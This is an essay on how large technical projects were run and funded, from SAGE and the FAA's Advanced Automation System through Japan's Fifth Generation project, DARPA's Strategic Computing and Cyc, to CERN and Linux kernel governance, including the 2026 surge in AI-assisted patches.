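Tools that helped with more than coding could still save a lot of labour. For its next big contract, a control system for the Strategic Air Command, SDC created the programming language JOVIAL, which let one statement stand for several machine instructions. The new operating program was more than four times the size of SAGE's, yet Baum reports that the system took less than half the programming labour. Some of the saving may have come from SDC's experience of building an earlier system of this kind.

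Lincoln also built tools during SAGE, which contributed to the delay. Before the main program was finished, its managers decided to write about 40,000 instructions that helped inexperienced people write and test programs. Everett thought that this choice delayed the schedule by a year, but that the team stayed in control of the work afterwards. According to Benington, later modifications were never more than several weeks late.

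Jacobs blamed the delay on estimates that had been far too low. He also found that the program could not handle the intended number of aircraft within one rotation of a long-range radar, about 17 seconds. The team dropped some functions and rewrote others. When he told the project office in New York about the delay, staff there were alarmed but also relieved, because it would hide unreported delays elsewhere.

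Benington thought the biggest mistake was expanding the prototype too much in one step. Lincoln had a working prototype of 35,000 instructions that performed the basic functions of air defence, and twenty people understood it in detail. The team then went straight to more than 100,000 instructions on a much more powerful computer. In 1983 he wrote that he should have built a framework able to hold 250,000 instructions, transferred only the prototype's 35,000 to it, and then tested and extended the system. He estimated that this would have halved the cost of the software.

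The estimate is one engineer's judgement, made more than 25 years later, but it fits what happened. A smaller first system would have revealed the shortage of computer time before the team wrote everything else. He also warned against reading the nine steps as an instruction to finish every specification before writing any code. He thought people should write specifications only after learning from a prototype how the software behaves.

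### How big was the program?

Published figures for the size of SAGE's software differ by a factor of two or more, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | What the figure covers | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Benington | All programs, about a quarter of them for air defence itself | Nearly 500,000 |
| Baum | Operating programs for three types of centre | 230,000 |
| Baum | Support and training programs, and compilers | 870,000 |
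| Jacobs | The main operating program | Over 100,000 |
| Jacobs | Programs that analysed recorded data | Well over 1,000,000 |

SDC also kept adding to the software, so any figure for its size depends on the date. In both Benington's and Baum's counts, the programs that did the air-defence work were only a fifth to a quarter of the total, so a cost estimate based on them alone would have left out most of the software.

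### Overtaken by missiles

The first SAGE sector went into service in mid-1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik. A rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a bomb, and SAGE could not stop missiles. By the early 1960s, before all the sites were ready, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. The direction centres were also vulnerable to a nuclear strike.

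In early 1960, SAGE and the related training programme provided 80% of SDC's income. The Air Force planned to move SAGE into underground centres, and SDC had hired and trained many people for them. The government cancelled the plan that March, putting about 300 jobs at risk. For three days the affected staff went from desk to desk in a common room, interviewing for posts at other sites. Anyone who received an offer had to accept it or leave the company. This kept layoffs below 100.

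The Air Force kept SAGE in service because bombers remained a threat, and several direction centres were still working in 1981. SDC kept revising the software for new weapons and radars, although adding a function usually meant altering other parts of the program to stay within the computer's fixed storage. SAGE never faced a real attack, so nobody knows how well it would have worked in a war.

Software buyers in the Defense Department drew different lessons from SAGE. The Air Force had developed the system through continual change, with several new versions a year, and came to see this as the natural way to build such systems. In the 1960s the Defense Department wanted suppliers to commit to performance, cost and schedule in advance. Searle and colleagues noted in 1969 that people were still arguing about whether such commitments were feasible for computer programs.

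### The Advanced Automation System

In the early 1980s the FAA introduced the Advanced Automation System, a project to replace the computers and controllers' workstations at airport towers, at the terminal facilities that handle aircraft near airports, and at the *en-route centres* that handle them between airports. The agency also planned to merge more than 230 facilities into 23. It paid IBM and Hughes Aircraft to produce competing designs, which cost about $700 million, and in July 1988 it chose IBM to build the system under a $3.5 billion contract, of which $1.9 billion was for optional work.

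Much of the software work was done under cost-plus-incentive contracts, in which the customer pays the supplier's actual costs plus a fee that depends partly on keeping those costs down. This suits work that nobody can price in advance, but it leaves the customer paying for most of the delays. DuPont had built the plutonium plant for its costs plus one dollar, so paying a supplier's costs need not ruin a project. But the customer must be able to tell how well the work is going, and the FAA had too few software specialists to do so. After a 1992 review criticised its monitoring, the FAA added two people to the branch that oversaw the software.

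The FAA also wanted key parts of the system to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. SAGE had run 98% of the time, which left it unavailable for about a week a year, although neighbouring centres could extend their coverage. IBM's software had to detect its own failures and recover without losing data, which made the design very complicated. The FAA later relaxed the limit to five minutes a year.

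Other requirements kept changing. The FAA took years to settle the format of the electronic strips that would show controllers each flight's details. In 1993 it gave up most of the plan to merge facilities, so the software for terminals needed a redesign costing about $100 million. By 1994, IBM had added, changed or deleted each line of code in the central part of the system once, on average.

GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 1993 that the estimated cost of the FAA's Advanced Automation System had risen from $2.5 billion in 1983 to $5.1 billion, and that its completion date had moved from 1994 to 2002. *Advanced Automation System* (Li, 1994), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee a year later, gave a new official figure of $5.9 billion, excluding early research. An FAA task force thought $6.9 billion more likely. Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the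 $2.9 billion requested, so lack of money was not the main problem. Li blamed an overambitious plan, weak oversight and indecision about requirements.

The FAA broke up the project in 1994. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998) describes the very different outcomes of the project's five parts.

| Part | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Communications equipment | Connect en-route centres to radars and other systems | Completed |
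| En-route workstations | New displays, consoles and software | Scaled back and renamed; first site due in October 1998 |
| Terminal system | Similar workstations for terminal facilities | Cancelled; Raytheon won a contract for a replacement in 1996 |
| Tower system | Automate airport control towers | Abandoned as unaffordable |
| Area control system | Replace the main en-route computers and plan more efficient routes | Cancelled, though work on route planning continued |

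The FAA completed only the simplest part, which could work with the existing computers. The cancelled terminal and area control systems depended on software from the en-route workstations, so delays to that software held them up too. Parnas's method of dividing programs was meant to limit this kind of dependence.

GAO calculated in 1998 that the government had spent $1.1 billion of the $2.6 billion on equipment and software that later projects could use, and had wasted the other $1.5 billion. The inspector general estimated the same loss. Technical problems remained after the project was broken up, and in 1995 GAO found that the surviving en-route system still had unstable software.

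According to the inspector general, many of the problems arose because the FAA tried to do research, development and production at the same time. SAGE's builders had done this too, but they started from a working prototype and dropped functions that did not fit. For nearly twenty years, the Air Force also posted its own officers to SDC, where they could settle questions about what users needed. The SAGE team still finished a year late, so these precautions reduced the problems but did not prevent them.

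### How often do costs run away?

In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects, most of them at American public agencies. The average project cost 27% more than its budget, but one in six went over budget by an average of 200% and took almost 70% longer than planned. These figures imply that the other five in six came in slightly under budget on average.

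The Advanced Automation System was a runaway project. Its estimated cost rose by about 180% between 1983 and 1994, from $2.5 billion to as much as $7 billion. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, and the project was still unfinished by then.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues later studied 5,392 projects, in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022). They found that the overruns followed a *power law*, in which the chance of an overrun larger than *x* is

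P(overrun > *x*) = *C* × *x*^(−*α*)

for large values of *x*, where *C* and *α* are constants. Each doubling of the overrun divides its probability by the same amount, so very large overruns stay fairly common. In a bell curve, the probability falls faster and faster.

Suppose one project in ten goes more than 100% over budget. If overruns follow a power law with *α* = 1.5, about one project in 80 goes more than 400% over. If they follow a bell curve centred on the budget, about one in 7 million goes that far over. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a manager who assumes a bell curve would treat a fivefold cost as impossible.

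The 2022 study also offered an explanation for the power law. In a computer simulation, trouble in one component spread to others that depended on it, and a few of these chain reactions became very large. Dependence between components can therefore produce a power law, though other causes could too. This explanation is consistent with what happened to the FAA's en-route software.

A reserve equal to the average overrun, 27%, is therefore more than most projects need and far too little for a runaway. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggested that executives ask whether their company could survive if its largest technology project went 400% over budget and delivered only a quarter to half of the expected benefits. An organisation with a hundred medium-sized projects can expect about 17 runaways and spread their cost over the rest, but a government that puts everything into one project cannot spread the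 cost this way. It can limit its losses by building the system in stages that are useful on their own, as Benington recommended, and by setting in advance the most it will spend on each stage before stopping.

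## What became of earlier large programmes to build intelligent machines?

SAGE's builders and the FAA wanted software to support work that radar crews and air-traffic controllers already did, so they could describe in outline what it had to do. In the early 1980s, three large programmes set out to build machines that could reason, which is much harder to specify. The Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, the US Defense Department started Strategic Computing in 1983, and the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. All three relied heavily on programs that draw conclusions from facts and rules written by people. The best known of these were *expert systems*, which store a specialist's knowledge as rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection".

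### Researchers on loan

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded the Fifth Generation Computer Project to strengthen the country's computer industry. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the technical aim was to build large parallel computers, which split a job among many processors, and use them for AI. The software would use *logic programming*, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for an answer that follows from them. MITI set up a central laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and paid for work inside companies. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

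Those engineers were on *secondment*, lent to ICOT by Fujitsu and its rivals for a few years. Researchers in Japan seldom changed jobs, so a new institute could not easily hire experienced ones. *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri and colleagues, 1997) found that borrowing them was an effective solution. The companies also benefited, because the engineers returned with experience of advanced research.

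A drawback of secondment is that it builds turnover into a project. The normal assignment was three years, according to *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, by the British computer scientist Warren. If everyone stays for three years, a third of the staff leaves each year, compared with about a fifth at SDC, which maintained SAGE's software. ICOT eased the problem by keeping people longer, and by the final stage many had been there for four or five years, according to ICOT's Shunichi Uchida in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994). When they left, ICOT had to negotiate with their companies for replacements.

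Uchida also gives the budget and staffing for the last four years, including a two-year follow-on project that began in April 1993.

| Year from April | Budget | ICOT staff | Staff from contracted companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | ¥7.2 billion | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | ¥3.6 billion | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | ¥1.3 billion | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | ¥1.3 billion | 40 | 50 |

The workforce fell from about 590 to 90 in two years. The seconded researchers had jobs to go back to, which made the project easier to wind down than Apollo or SAGE. About 30 other researchers moved to major universities.

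### Why companies did not want the machines

ICOT and its partners built their parallel computers in five models, some with about 1,000 processors. They also wrote an operating system and a programming language called KL1. Uchida reports that a theorem-proving program sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors and later solved some open problems in algebra. Other programs compared protein sequences and predicted possible judgements in criminal cases.

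The project had planned to use the logic language Prolog, but its designers changed course when they tried to combine logic programming with parallel computing. A Prolog program tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries another. KL1, the language they adopted instead, commits to the first rule whose conditions hold. This makes it easier to divide the work among processors, but programmers have to write much of the searching themselves, which logic programming was meant to do for them.

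Around the end of the project, a committee convened by MITI judged the results academically impressive but too far from market needs for companies to sell within a few years. Most of the software was written in KL1 and ran only on ICOT's machines. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, another outside assessment, adds that this kept other researchers from using the software and reporting its faults. ICOT lent some machines to other institutes, which made little use of them.

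*A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), which favours a rival approach to parallel programming, argues that ordinary single-processor computers were improving so quickly that machines with many linked processors struggled to compete. Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. The follow-on project then spent two years adapting the software to standard computers by translating KL1 into C, a common programming language. By late 1994, more than 2,100 people had downloaded some of the software.

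Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, object that the project was meant only to carry out basic research for the benefit of the international community, never to make Japanese industry more competitive. That is hard to reconcile with MITI's original aim of helping the computer industry. But if the aim was basic research, the management was unsuitable. Warren thought that the plan, with its fixed length, phases, milestones and promised hardware, suited an industrial development project and left too little room to reconsider the research or change direction.

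### A pyramid with a timetable

Fear of the Japanese project helped to persuade Congress to fund an American one. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities and companies to do research for the military, spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993. The fullest history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding. The historians never gained complete access to the agency's records and relied partly on documents from former employees' garages and attics.

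Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, drew the programme as a pyramid. Shared tools and services for researchers were at the bottom, followed by microchips, computer designs and AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. Kahn expected progress to flow upwards and thought research was too unpredictable to promise particular products.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products. He therefore added a timetable for three: a driverless army vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a planning system for naval commanders. The published plan contained both the pyramid and the timetable, and nobody reconciled them. DARPA started the three applications at the same time as the research they depended on. The application developers had to build with existing technology while leaving room for components that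 did not yet exist.

Expert systems were the most important of these components, since all three products needed them. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted a general-purpose system that any project could fill with its own knowledge, and that could hold 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second. It hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build this system. Both produced useful software, but neither produced the general system, and application developers had to write their own.

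Part of the trouble was organisational. After IntelliCorp's research leader left in 1987, each researcher concentrated on one piece and nobody worked on combining the pieces. But the technical problem was more serious. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that year, argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow subjects and not through any general principle. If Schwartz was right, faster computers would not make expert systems generally intelligent.

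### Eight plans in ten years

Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had recruited to run the programme, all left within months of each other in 1985. DARPA had seven directors between 1983 and 1993, including one acting director. DARPA's computing office had six technical managers in early summer 1983, and none of them was still there in 1987, when the programme had 153 projects at 91 institutions.

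The army vehicle shows the effect of these changes. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had asked Carnegie Mellon University to combine the work of eleven other vision research teams and deliver a finished system to Martin Marietta, the company building the vehicle. Saul Amarel, who became head of the computing office in 1985, doubted that parts made separately would fit together well, and encouraged Carnegie Mellon to concentrate on its own test vehicle, NavLab, and ignore the other teams' work. Schwartz, Amarel's successor, cancelled Martin Marietta's vehicle and gave NavLab more money. Each decision was defensible, but together they left Martin Marietta without the planned vision system.

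Funding was also unreliable. Congress cut defence research for 1986, and a new law to reduce the federal deficit required further cuts. President Reagan exempted his missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, from those further cuts. The combined budget of the two DARPA offices that did most of the computing research fell by 31% between January and July 1986, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million. Amarel spent much of the next two years trying to win the money back.

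Schwartz did not believe that DARPA could achieve machine intelligence by spending more. "If you don't have the idea, you can't create it by a crash program", he said. He preferred to fund whatever was already advancing, which he compared to a surfer catching a wave. Under him, the office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Stephen Squires, who ran the research on parallel computers, gained influence, and fast computing gradually replaced machine intelligence as the goal. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993 with no formal review of what the $1 billion had bought.

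Strategic Computing had funded some valuable work. A service called MOSIS let university researchers have their own chip designs manufactured. An expert system for the Navy's Pacific Fleet did work in 90 minutes that usually took staff 15 hours. Software for planning military transport reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to cover all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI. But the components never formed the single system that Kahn had planned.

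Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA's Strategic Computing programme failed because its parts were never connected, but they doubt that any plan could have connected them. Apollo's managers could plan how parts would fit together because those parts already existed or were within reach, whereas DARPA was trying to schedule the integration of parts that researchers still had to invent.

### Forty years of entering common sense by hand

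Cyc was a much smaller and steadier effort. Lenat had written a program for his 1976 doctoral thesis that started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, then ran out of interesting things to try. Lenat concluded that an intelligent program needed a huge stock of common sense, and that people would have to enter it by hand. After that, he expected the system to learn for itself by reading and experimenting.

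Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed partly in response to the Fifth Generation, and moved the work to a separate company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. The staff wrote each piece of knowledge as a statement in formal logic, so that the computer could combine it with others. A well-chosen statement can replace many others. For example, given 10,000 facts about how biologists classify living things and one rule, that two groups share no members unless one contains the other, Cyc can work out that no mouse is a moose, and the equivalent for about 50 million pairs of groups.

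By 1995 the Cyc project had used about 100 person-years, and its staff had entered roughly a million assertions by hand (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) gives totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That averages 50 people over 40 years and a little under $7 per assertion.

These figures also suggest that Cyc was far from teaching itself. The staff had entered about 10,000 statements per person-year by 1995, and the average for the whole project was 15,000. If Cyc had begun to learn on its own, the rate should have risen much more steeply. The comparison is rough, because later staff also worked for customers and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of statement.

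Military and intelligence agencies probably provided about half of Cycorp's money before 2010, and commercial customers seem to have provided all of it since 2016. The CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic were among those who sought its help, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. At the Cleveland Clinic, the company Lucid used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request in ordinary English, and the system was supposed to explain why it chose each patient, as MIT Technology Review reported in *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Liu found that Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods for expert systems and databases, and that its supposed general intelligence gave it no visible advantage over larger competitors.

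Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came, and the system never performed on public tests that would have let outsiders compare it with other systems. Cycorp's secrecy makes it hard to know what the system can do, but after 40 years it is reasonable to count the lack of public evidence against it. Ramanathan Guha, a computer scientist who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that many new ideas came out of it, including ways to represent context. The software developer Stephen Wolfram called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but he had never managed to use it.

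### Could better management have saved them?

Better management could probably have got more out of all three programmes, but it is unlikely to have produced the intelligent machines they promised. Cyc is the clearest case, because it had one leader, one goal and enough income for four decades, all of which Strategic Computing badly lacked, and it still did not reach general intelligence.

Strategic Computing is a second test, because the same agency funded several kinds of AI through the same budget cuts and changes of manager. Computer vision and general-purpose expert systems fell far short of their targets, but speech recognition met or exceeded its own. By 1987, Carnegie Mellon's system could recognise 1,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker with 95% accuracy, though it ran more slowly than people talk.

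Speech researchers had adopted methods that learned from data, so nobody had to write a rule for each case. Their programs used recordings to calculate how likely each sound was to belong to a particular word. They also counted which words tend to follow each other, so they rated "turn right" as more likely than "turn write" even though the two sound identical. Speech may also have been an easier problem than vision, so the comparison doesn't prove that the methods made the difference, but poor management can't explain why speech succeeded and vision didn't.

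In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, the pseudonymous writer Gwern goes further and argues that DARPA's managers had little to do with the failures. In Gwern's view, expert systems and driverless vehicles failed because the methods did not work yet or needed computing power that nobody had. This fits most of the evidence, but it understates how much the way a programme is organised affects how long people persist with a failing approach. ICOT had fixed its milestones years in advance. Cycorp faced few outside tests that might have forced Lenat to reconsider. Turnover at DARPA was disruptive, but it brought in Schwartz, who was willing to stop funding what wasn't working.

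Schwartz also put some money into neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical connections and later became the basis of modern AI. But backing them heavily in the 1980s would probably not have been enough. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network to recognise objects in photographs far more accurately than its rivals. The training used 1.2 million labelled photographs and took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Together the cards could do about 3 trillion calculations a second at full speed. DARPA's best-known parallel computer, the Connection Machine 2, sustained at most 10 billion a second in 1988, so it would have needed about five years to do what the cards could do in six days. The real gap was smaller, because the cards did not always run at full speed. But nobody in 1988 had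 a comparable set of labelled photographs either.

Small groups made several of the later advances. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They chose general methods that improve with more data and compute, so they benefited from every new generation of chips, while ICOT's special machines fell further behind. *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens's evaluation of the Japanese project, had recommended a similar approach, with smaller, more independent research groups writing software for general-purpose machines and leaving the hardware to industry.

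These groups were small only because other people had already done much of the work. Tens of thousands of online workers had helped label the photographs, and video game players had paid for the development of the chips. Once researchers knew the methods worked, companies had a reason to hire hundreds of specialists to scale them up. ICOT and DARPA had recruited large teams before anyone had a method that could be scaled.

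## Which large technical efforts have lasted for decades, and how?

Cyc lasted forty years with about fifty people, but some much larger efforts have also lasted for decades. The particle-physics laboratory CERN has run since 1954 on government funding. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has grown since 1991 mainly through the work of people whose employers use it. Bell Labs did long-term research for six decades with money from American telephone customers, then lost that income.

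### A treaty that is slow to leave

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force in September 1954, each member state pays in proportion to its net national income, averaged over the latest three years with available figures. CERN's *The convention is complete* describes this principle as paying according to means. The Council, made up of delegates from the member states, sets the shares every three years and can cap any state's share of a programme. Each state has one vote regardless of how much it pays, so Germany, which provides about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Slovenia.

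A government that withdraws from CERN remains a member until the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, so a state that gave notice in March 2027 would pay until the end of 2028. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain came back in 1983. That is two withdrawals in more than a thousand country-years of membership, and the remaining members kept the laboratory going both times.

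The Council approves the budget by a two-thirds vote and appoints a Director-General for a fixed period. The Director-General and the staff may not take instructions from any government. A new programme needs the support of two-thirds of all member states, currently 17 of 25. A state can decline to join programmes outside a basic core, so the majority can go ahead without forcing the others to pay.

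### Thousands of physicists with other employers

CERN employs about 2,500 people, who mainly build and run the accelerators. Experiments such as ATLAS belong to collaborations of outside institutes. A collaboration can't hire its own physicists, and it can't sue an institute that doesn't meet its commitments, because the memorandum of understanding between them isn't legally binding. Equipment contributions are valued at the cost of materials and industrial contracts, excluding wages, so an institute in a low-wage country gets the same credit for the same part. A board of funding agencies checks progress twice a year. Institutes share common running costs roughly in proportion to how many scientists with doctorates each has.

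In ATLAS, each institute has one representative and one vote on the collaboration board. The board elects the spokesperson, who serves for two years and can win a second term. The spokesperson can't dismiss a physicist who works for a university in another country, so persuasion matters a great deal, but the collaboration does control which results appear in its name.

That control works through internal review. A small group of physicists analyses the data and writes up the result, and an editorial board of collaboration members from outside the group checks the work. The draft then goes to the whole collaboration for comments, and thousands of people may sign the published paper. CERN also ran two large general-purpose experiments, ATLAS and CMS, with different detectors, so that each could check the other's results. Both teams reported the Higgs boson on the same day in July 2012.

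Internal review can still fail. In 2011 OPERA, a collaboration in Italy that studied neutrinos sent from CERN, announced that the particles had travelled faster than light. Some members had refused to sign the paper. The main cause was a badly connected optical cable. The spokesperson resigned in 2012 after a no-confidence vote that fell short of the required majority.

Dividing responsibility among institutes also makes people easier to replace. Physicists proposed the ATLAS detector in 1992 and expect to take data with it until about 2041, so almost nobody will work on it from beginning to end. Doctoral students typically leave after three or four years, but their university remains responsible for its part of the detector and recruits their replacements. Knowledge can still disappear when an institute loses a key engineer, but the loss is usually confined to one component.

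In return for this stability, CERN accepts slowness and a narrow purpose. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its income can't rise quickly, so when CERN found in 2001 that its new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned, it cut other research, borrowed money and spread the repayments over years. CERN is also exposed to political conflict. It ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, a decision that affected about 500 scientists.

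### The collider that Congress cancelled

The United States planned the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring 87 kilometres long under Texas that would have reached almost three times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. President Reagan approved it in 1987, when the estimated cost was $4.4 billion. By 1993 estimates had reached about $11 billion.

Congress had to approve money for the Superconducting Super Collider every year. The House voted to end the project in June 1992, but the Senate rescued it. In October 1993 the House voted against it again, by 282 to 143, and this time Congress cancelled it. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Around 2,000 people at the laboratory lost their jobs.

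*Tunnel Visions* (Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, 2015) gives several reasons for the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider. Managers from particle physics and the defence industry clashed over how to run the project. The government hoped for large contributions from abroad, especially from Japan, but had designed the machine as an American one and obtained almost nothing. The Cold War had ended, and new members of Congress had promised to cut the deficit.

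CERN's treaty was only part of the reason the Large Hadron Collider survived. CERN put the collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel it had already dug for an earlier accelerator, and its staff had run accelerators for decades. The Superconducting Super Collider laboratory in Texas started with empty land and had to hire a workforce while it designed the machine. But the treaty did affect how each government could respond to rising costs. American legislators could save billions by winning one vote, whereas a CERN member that objected could only argue for a cheaper plan or slowly withdraw while the other members remained.

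### How Linux changes every two months

Linux has lasted since 1991 without a treaty or a central development budget. Linus Torvalds began writing the kernel that year as a student in Helsinki, and it now runs on Android phones, most web servers and the computers that train AI models. Its source files have nearly 42 million lines.

Someone who wants to change the Linux kernel emails the change, called a *patch*, to the *maintainer* of that part, such as networking or sound. The maintainer may ask for corrections, reject the patch or add it to a separate copy of the kernel. *Linux kernel project continuity*, part of the kernel's documentation, describes more than 100 maintainers working this way, with Torvalds normally merging their collections into the main version. According to Xataka's *Linus Torvalds, desarrollador y fundador de Linux, sobre dirigir su empresa hoy* (2026), he now considers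 himself a project manager. He reads the maintainers' explanations and looks at the code only when something seems wrong, such as a suspicious edit or a failure to compile. This process depends on his trust in the maintainers. He finds conflicts between people more stressful than technical faults.

The Linux kernel has a new release every nine or ten weeks. Each cycle opens with a *merge window* of about two weeks, when Torvalds accepts new features at a rate of nearly 1,000 changes a day, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. After that, he accepts mainly fixes and publishes a test version about once a week until the kernel is stable. A feature that isn't ready waits for the next cycle, so it doesn't hold up everyone else's work. With OS/360, IBM instead fixed what the system had to include and let the date slip.

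Linus Torvalds enforces the Linux kernel's release schedule himself. On 24 November 2026 Ted Ts'o, who maintains a widely used file system, sent 41,197 new lines long after the merge window for new code had closed. Most were tests, and Ts'o described most of the bug fixes sent with them as AI-generated. LinuxStans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026) reports that Torvalds accepted the work but warned that he would ignore the next late submission like it. He also pointed out that fixes introduce bugs too.

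### Who pays for Linux

Employers pay most Linux kernel developers for at least some of their work. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, identified 227 employers whose staff contributed to the version released in February 2026. Intel's staff wrote 11% of the changes and Google's wrote 8%. People known to be working without an employer's support wrote 4%, and people whose employer Corbet didn't know wrote another 10%. Makers of chips and other hardware contribute heavily because customers want their products to work with Linux.

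A company gains more influence over the Linux kernel by employing the people who accept patches than by writing patches. Meta's staff wrote under 3% of the changes in Linux 6.11, but maintainers at Meta approved 12% of the changes written by other people, more than any other company. The top five companies approved 47%. *Some 6.11 development statistics*, from the kernel news site LWN, reports that this share had been similar for years, although the companies changed. If one company withdrew its maintainers, some parts of the kernel would suffer badly, but rivals that depend on the same code would have a reason to hire them.

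Turnover among new Linux kernel contributors is high. Corbet traced 5,424 people who made their first contribution between 2019 and mid-2022, and found that 36% contributed to only one release and a little under 20% were still contributing in 2025. Such turnover would badly hurt a company that had to train everyone, but a patch from someone who never returns is still useful if a maintainer understands it. The kernel can therefore lose most newcomers as long as enough of them stay to become maintainers.

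### Too many patches for the reviewers

The number of contributors has risen quickly in 2026, largely because AI tools make patches easier to write. The figures for Linux 7.3 come from Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* and exclude merge commits.

| | Linux 6.19 (February 2026) | Linux 7.3 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 14,344 | 18,765 |
| Developers | 2,141 | 3,021 |
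| First-time contributors | 333 | 807 |

The next merge window was larger still. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counts 19,671 commits, 58% more than the Linux 7.0 window earlier in the year.

Far fewer people review Linux kernel patches than send them. Even in the smaller 6.19 release, one networking maintainer, Jakub Kicinski, approved 991 changes by other people in 70 days, or 14 a day. In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a long-standing reviewer of memory-management code, stopped reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains. He blamed the volume of AI-generated patches, according to TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*.

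Other open-source projects have the same trouble. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports on a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and other software. In projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated. These maintainers worried more about burnout than about code quality, which was the main worry in smaller projects. The estimates count good submissions that involved AI along with careless ones, so they don't measure how much of the work was wasted.

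The flood of submissions may be easing in places. Three-quarters of maintainers in the survey already use AI to help check submissions. In November Torvalds passed on a report that one part of the kernel was receiving more AI-written fixes than AI-written bug reports, and he thought this might be the start of a wider change (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, 2026). A maintainer still has to judge the fixes, though.

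The Linux kernel's leaders have little power to make contributors follow rules. They asked contributors to label patches written with AI help, but only about 10% of the changes in the 7.3 cycle carried the label, although one senior maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used AI. At their annual summit in October, the maintainers agreed to drop the label, according to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Maintainers can refuse a patch, but they can't tell a company's engineers to spend less time writing drivers and more time reviewing. The project therefore has trouble getting unpopular work done, though it readily absorbs work that someone already wants to do.

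### What happens after Torvalds

For more than thirty years, Linux had no formal plan for replacing Torvalds. People worried about what would happen if he suddenly became unable to work, and kernel developers discussed a plan at their summit in Tokyo in December 2025. Dan Williams, a maintainer at Intel, proposed that the people invited to the most recent summit should decide on a replacement, because Torvalds and other developers already trust them. The project adopted the plan in early 2026.

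If Linus Torvalds can't continue leading the Linux kernel project or arrange a handover, the organiser of its Maintainers Summit has 72 hours to open a discussion with the summit's invitees and the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board. They meet as soon as possible, and a representative has to announce the next steps within two weeks. About 30 developers were invited to the 2026 summit, so at present they and the board would decide what happens next.

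The plan doesn't name a successor. The group could choose another single leader or share the job among several maintainers, according to LWN's *Leading items*. It's FOSS's *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?* reports that many people expect the job to go to Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the stable releases. He filled in for Torvalds in 2018, finishing the 4.19 release while Torvalds took a break. Several people can now make changes to the main repository, so releases can continue during the discussion.

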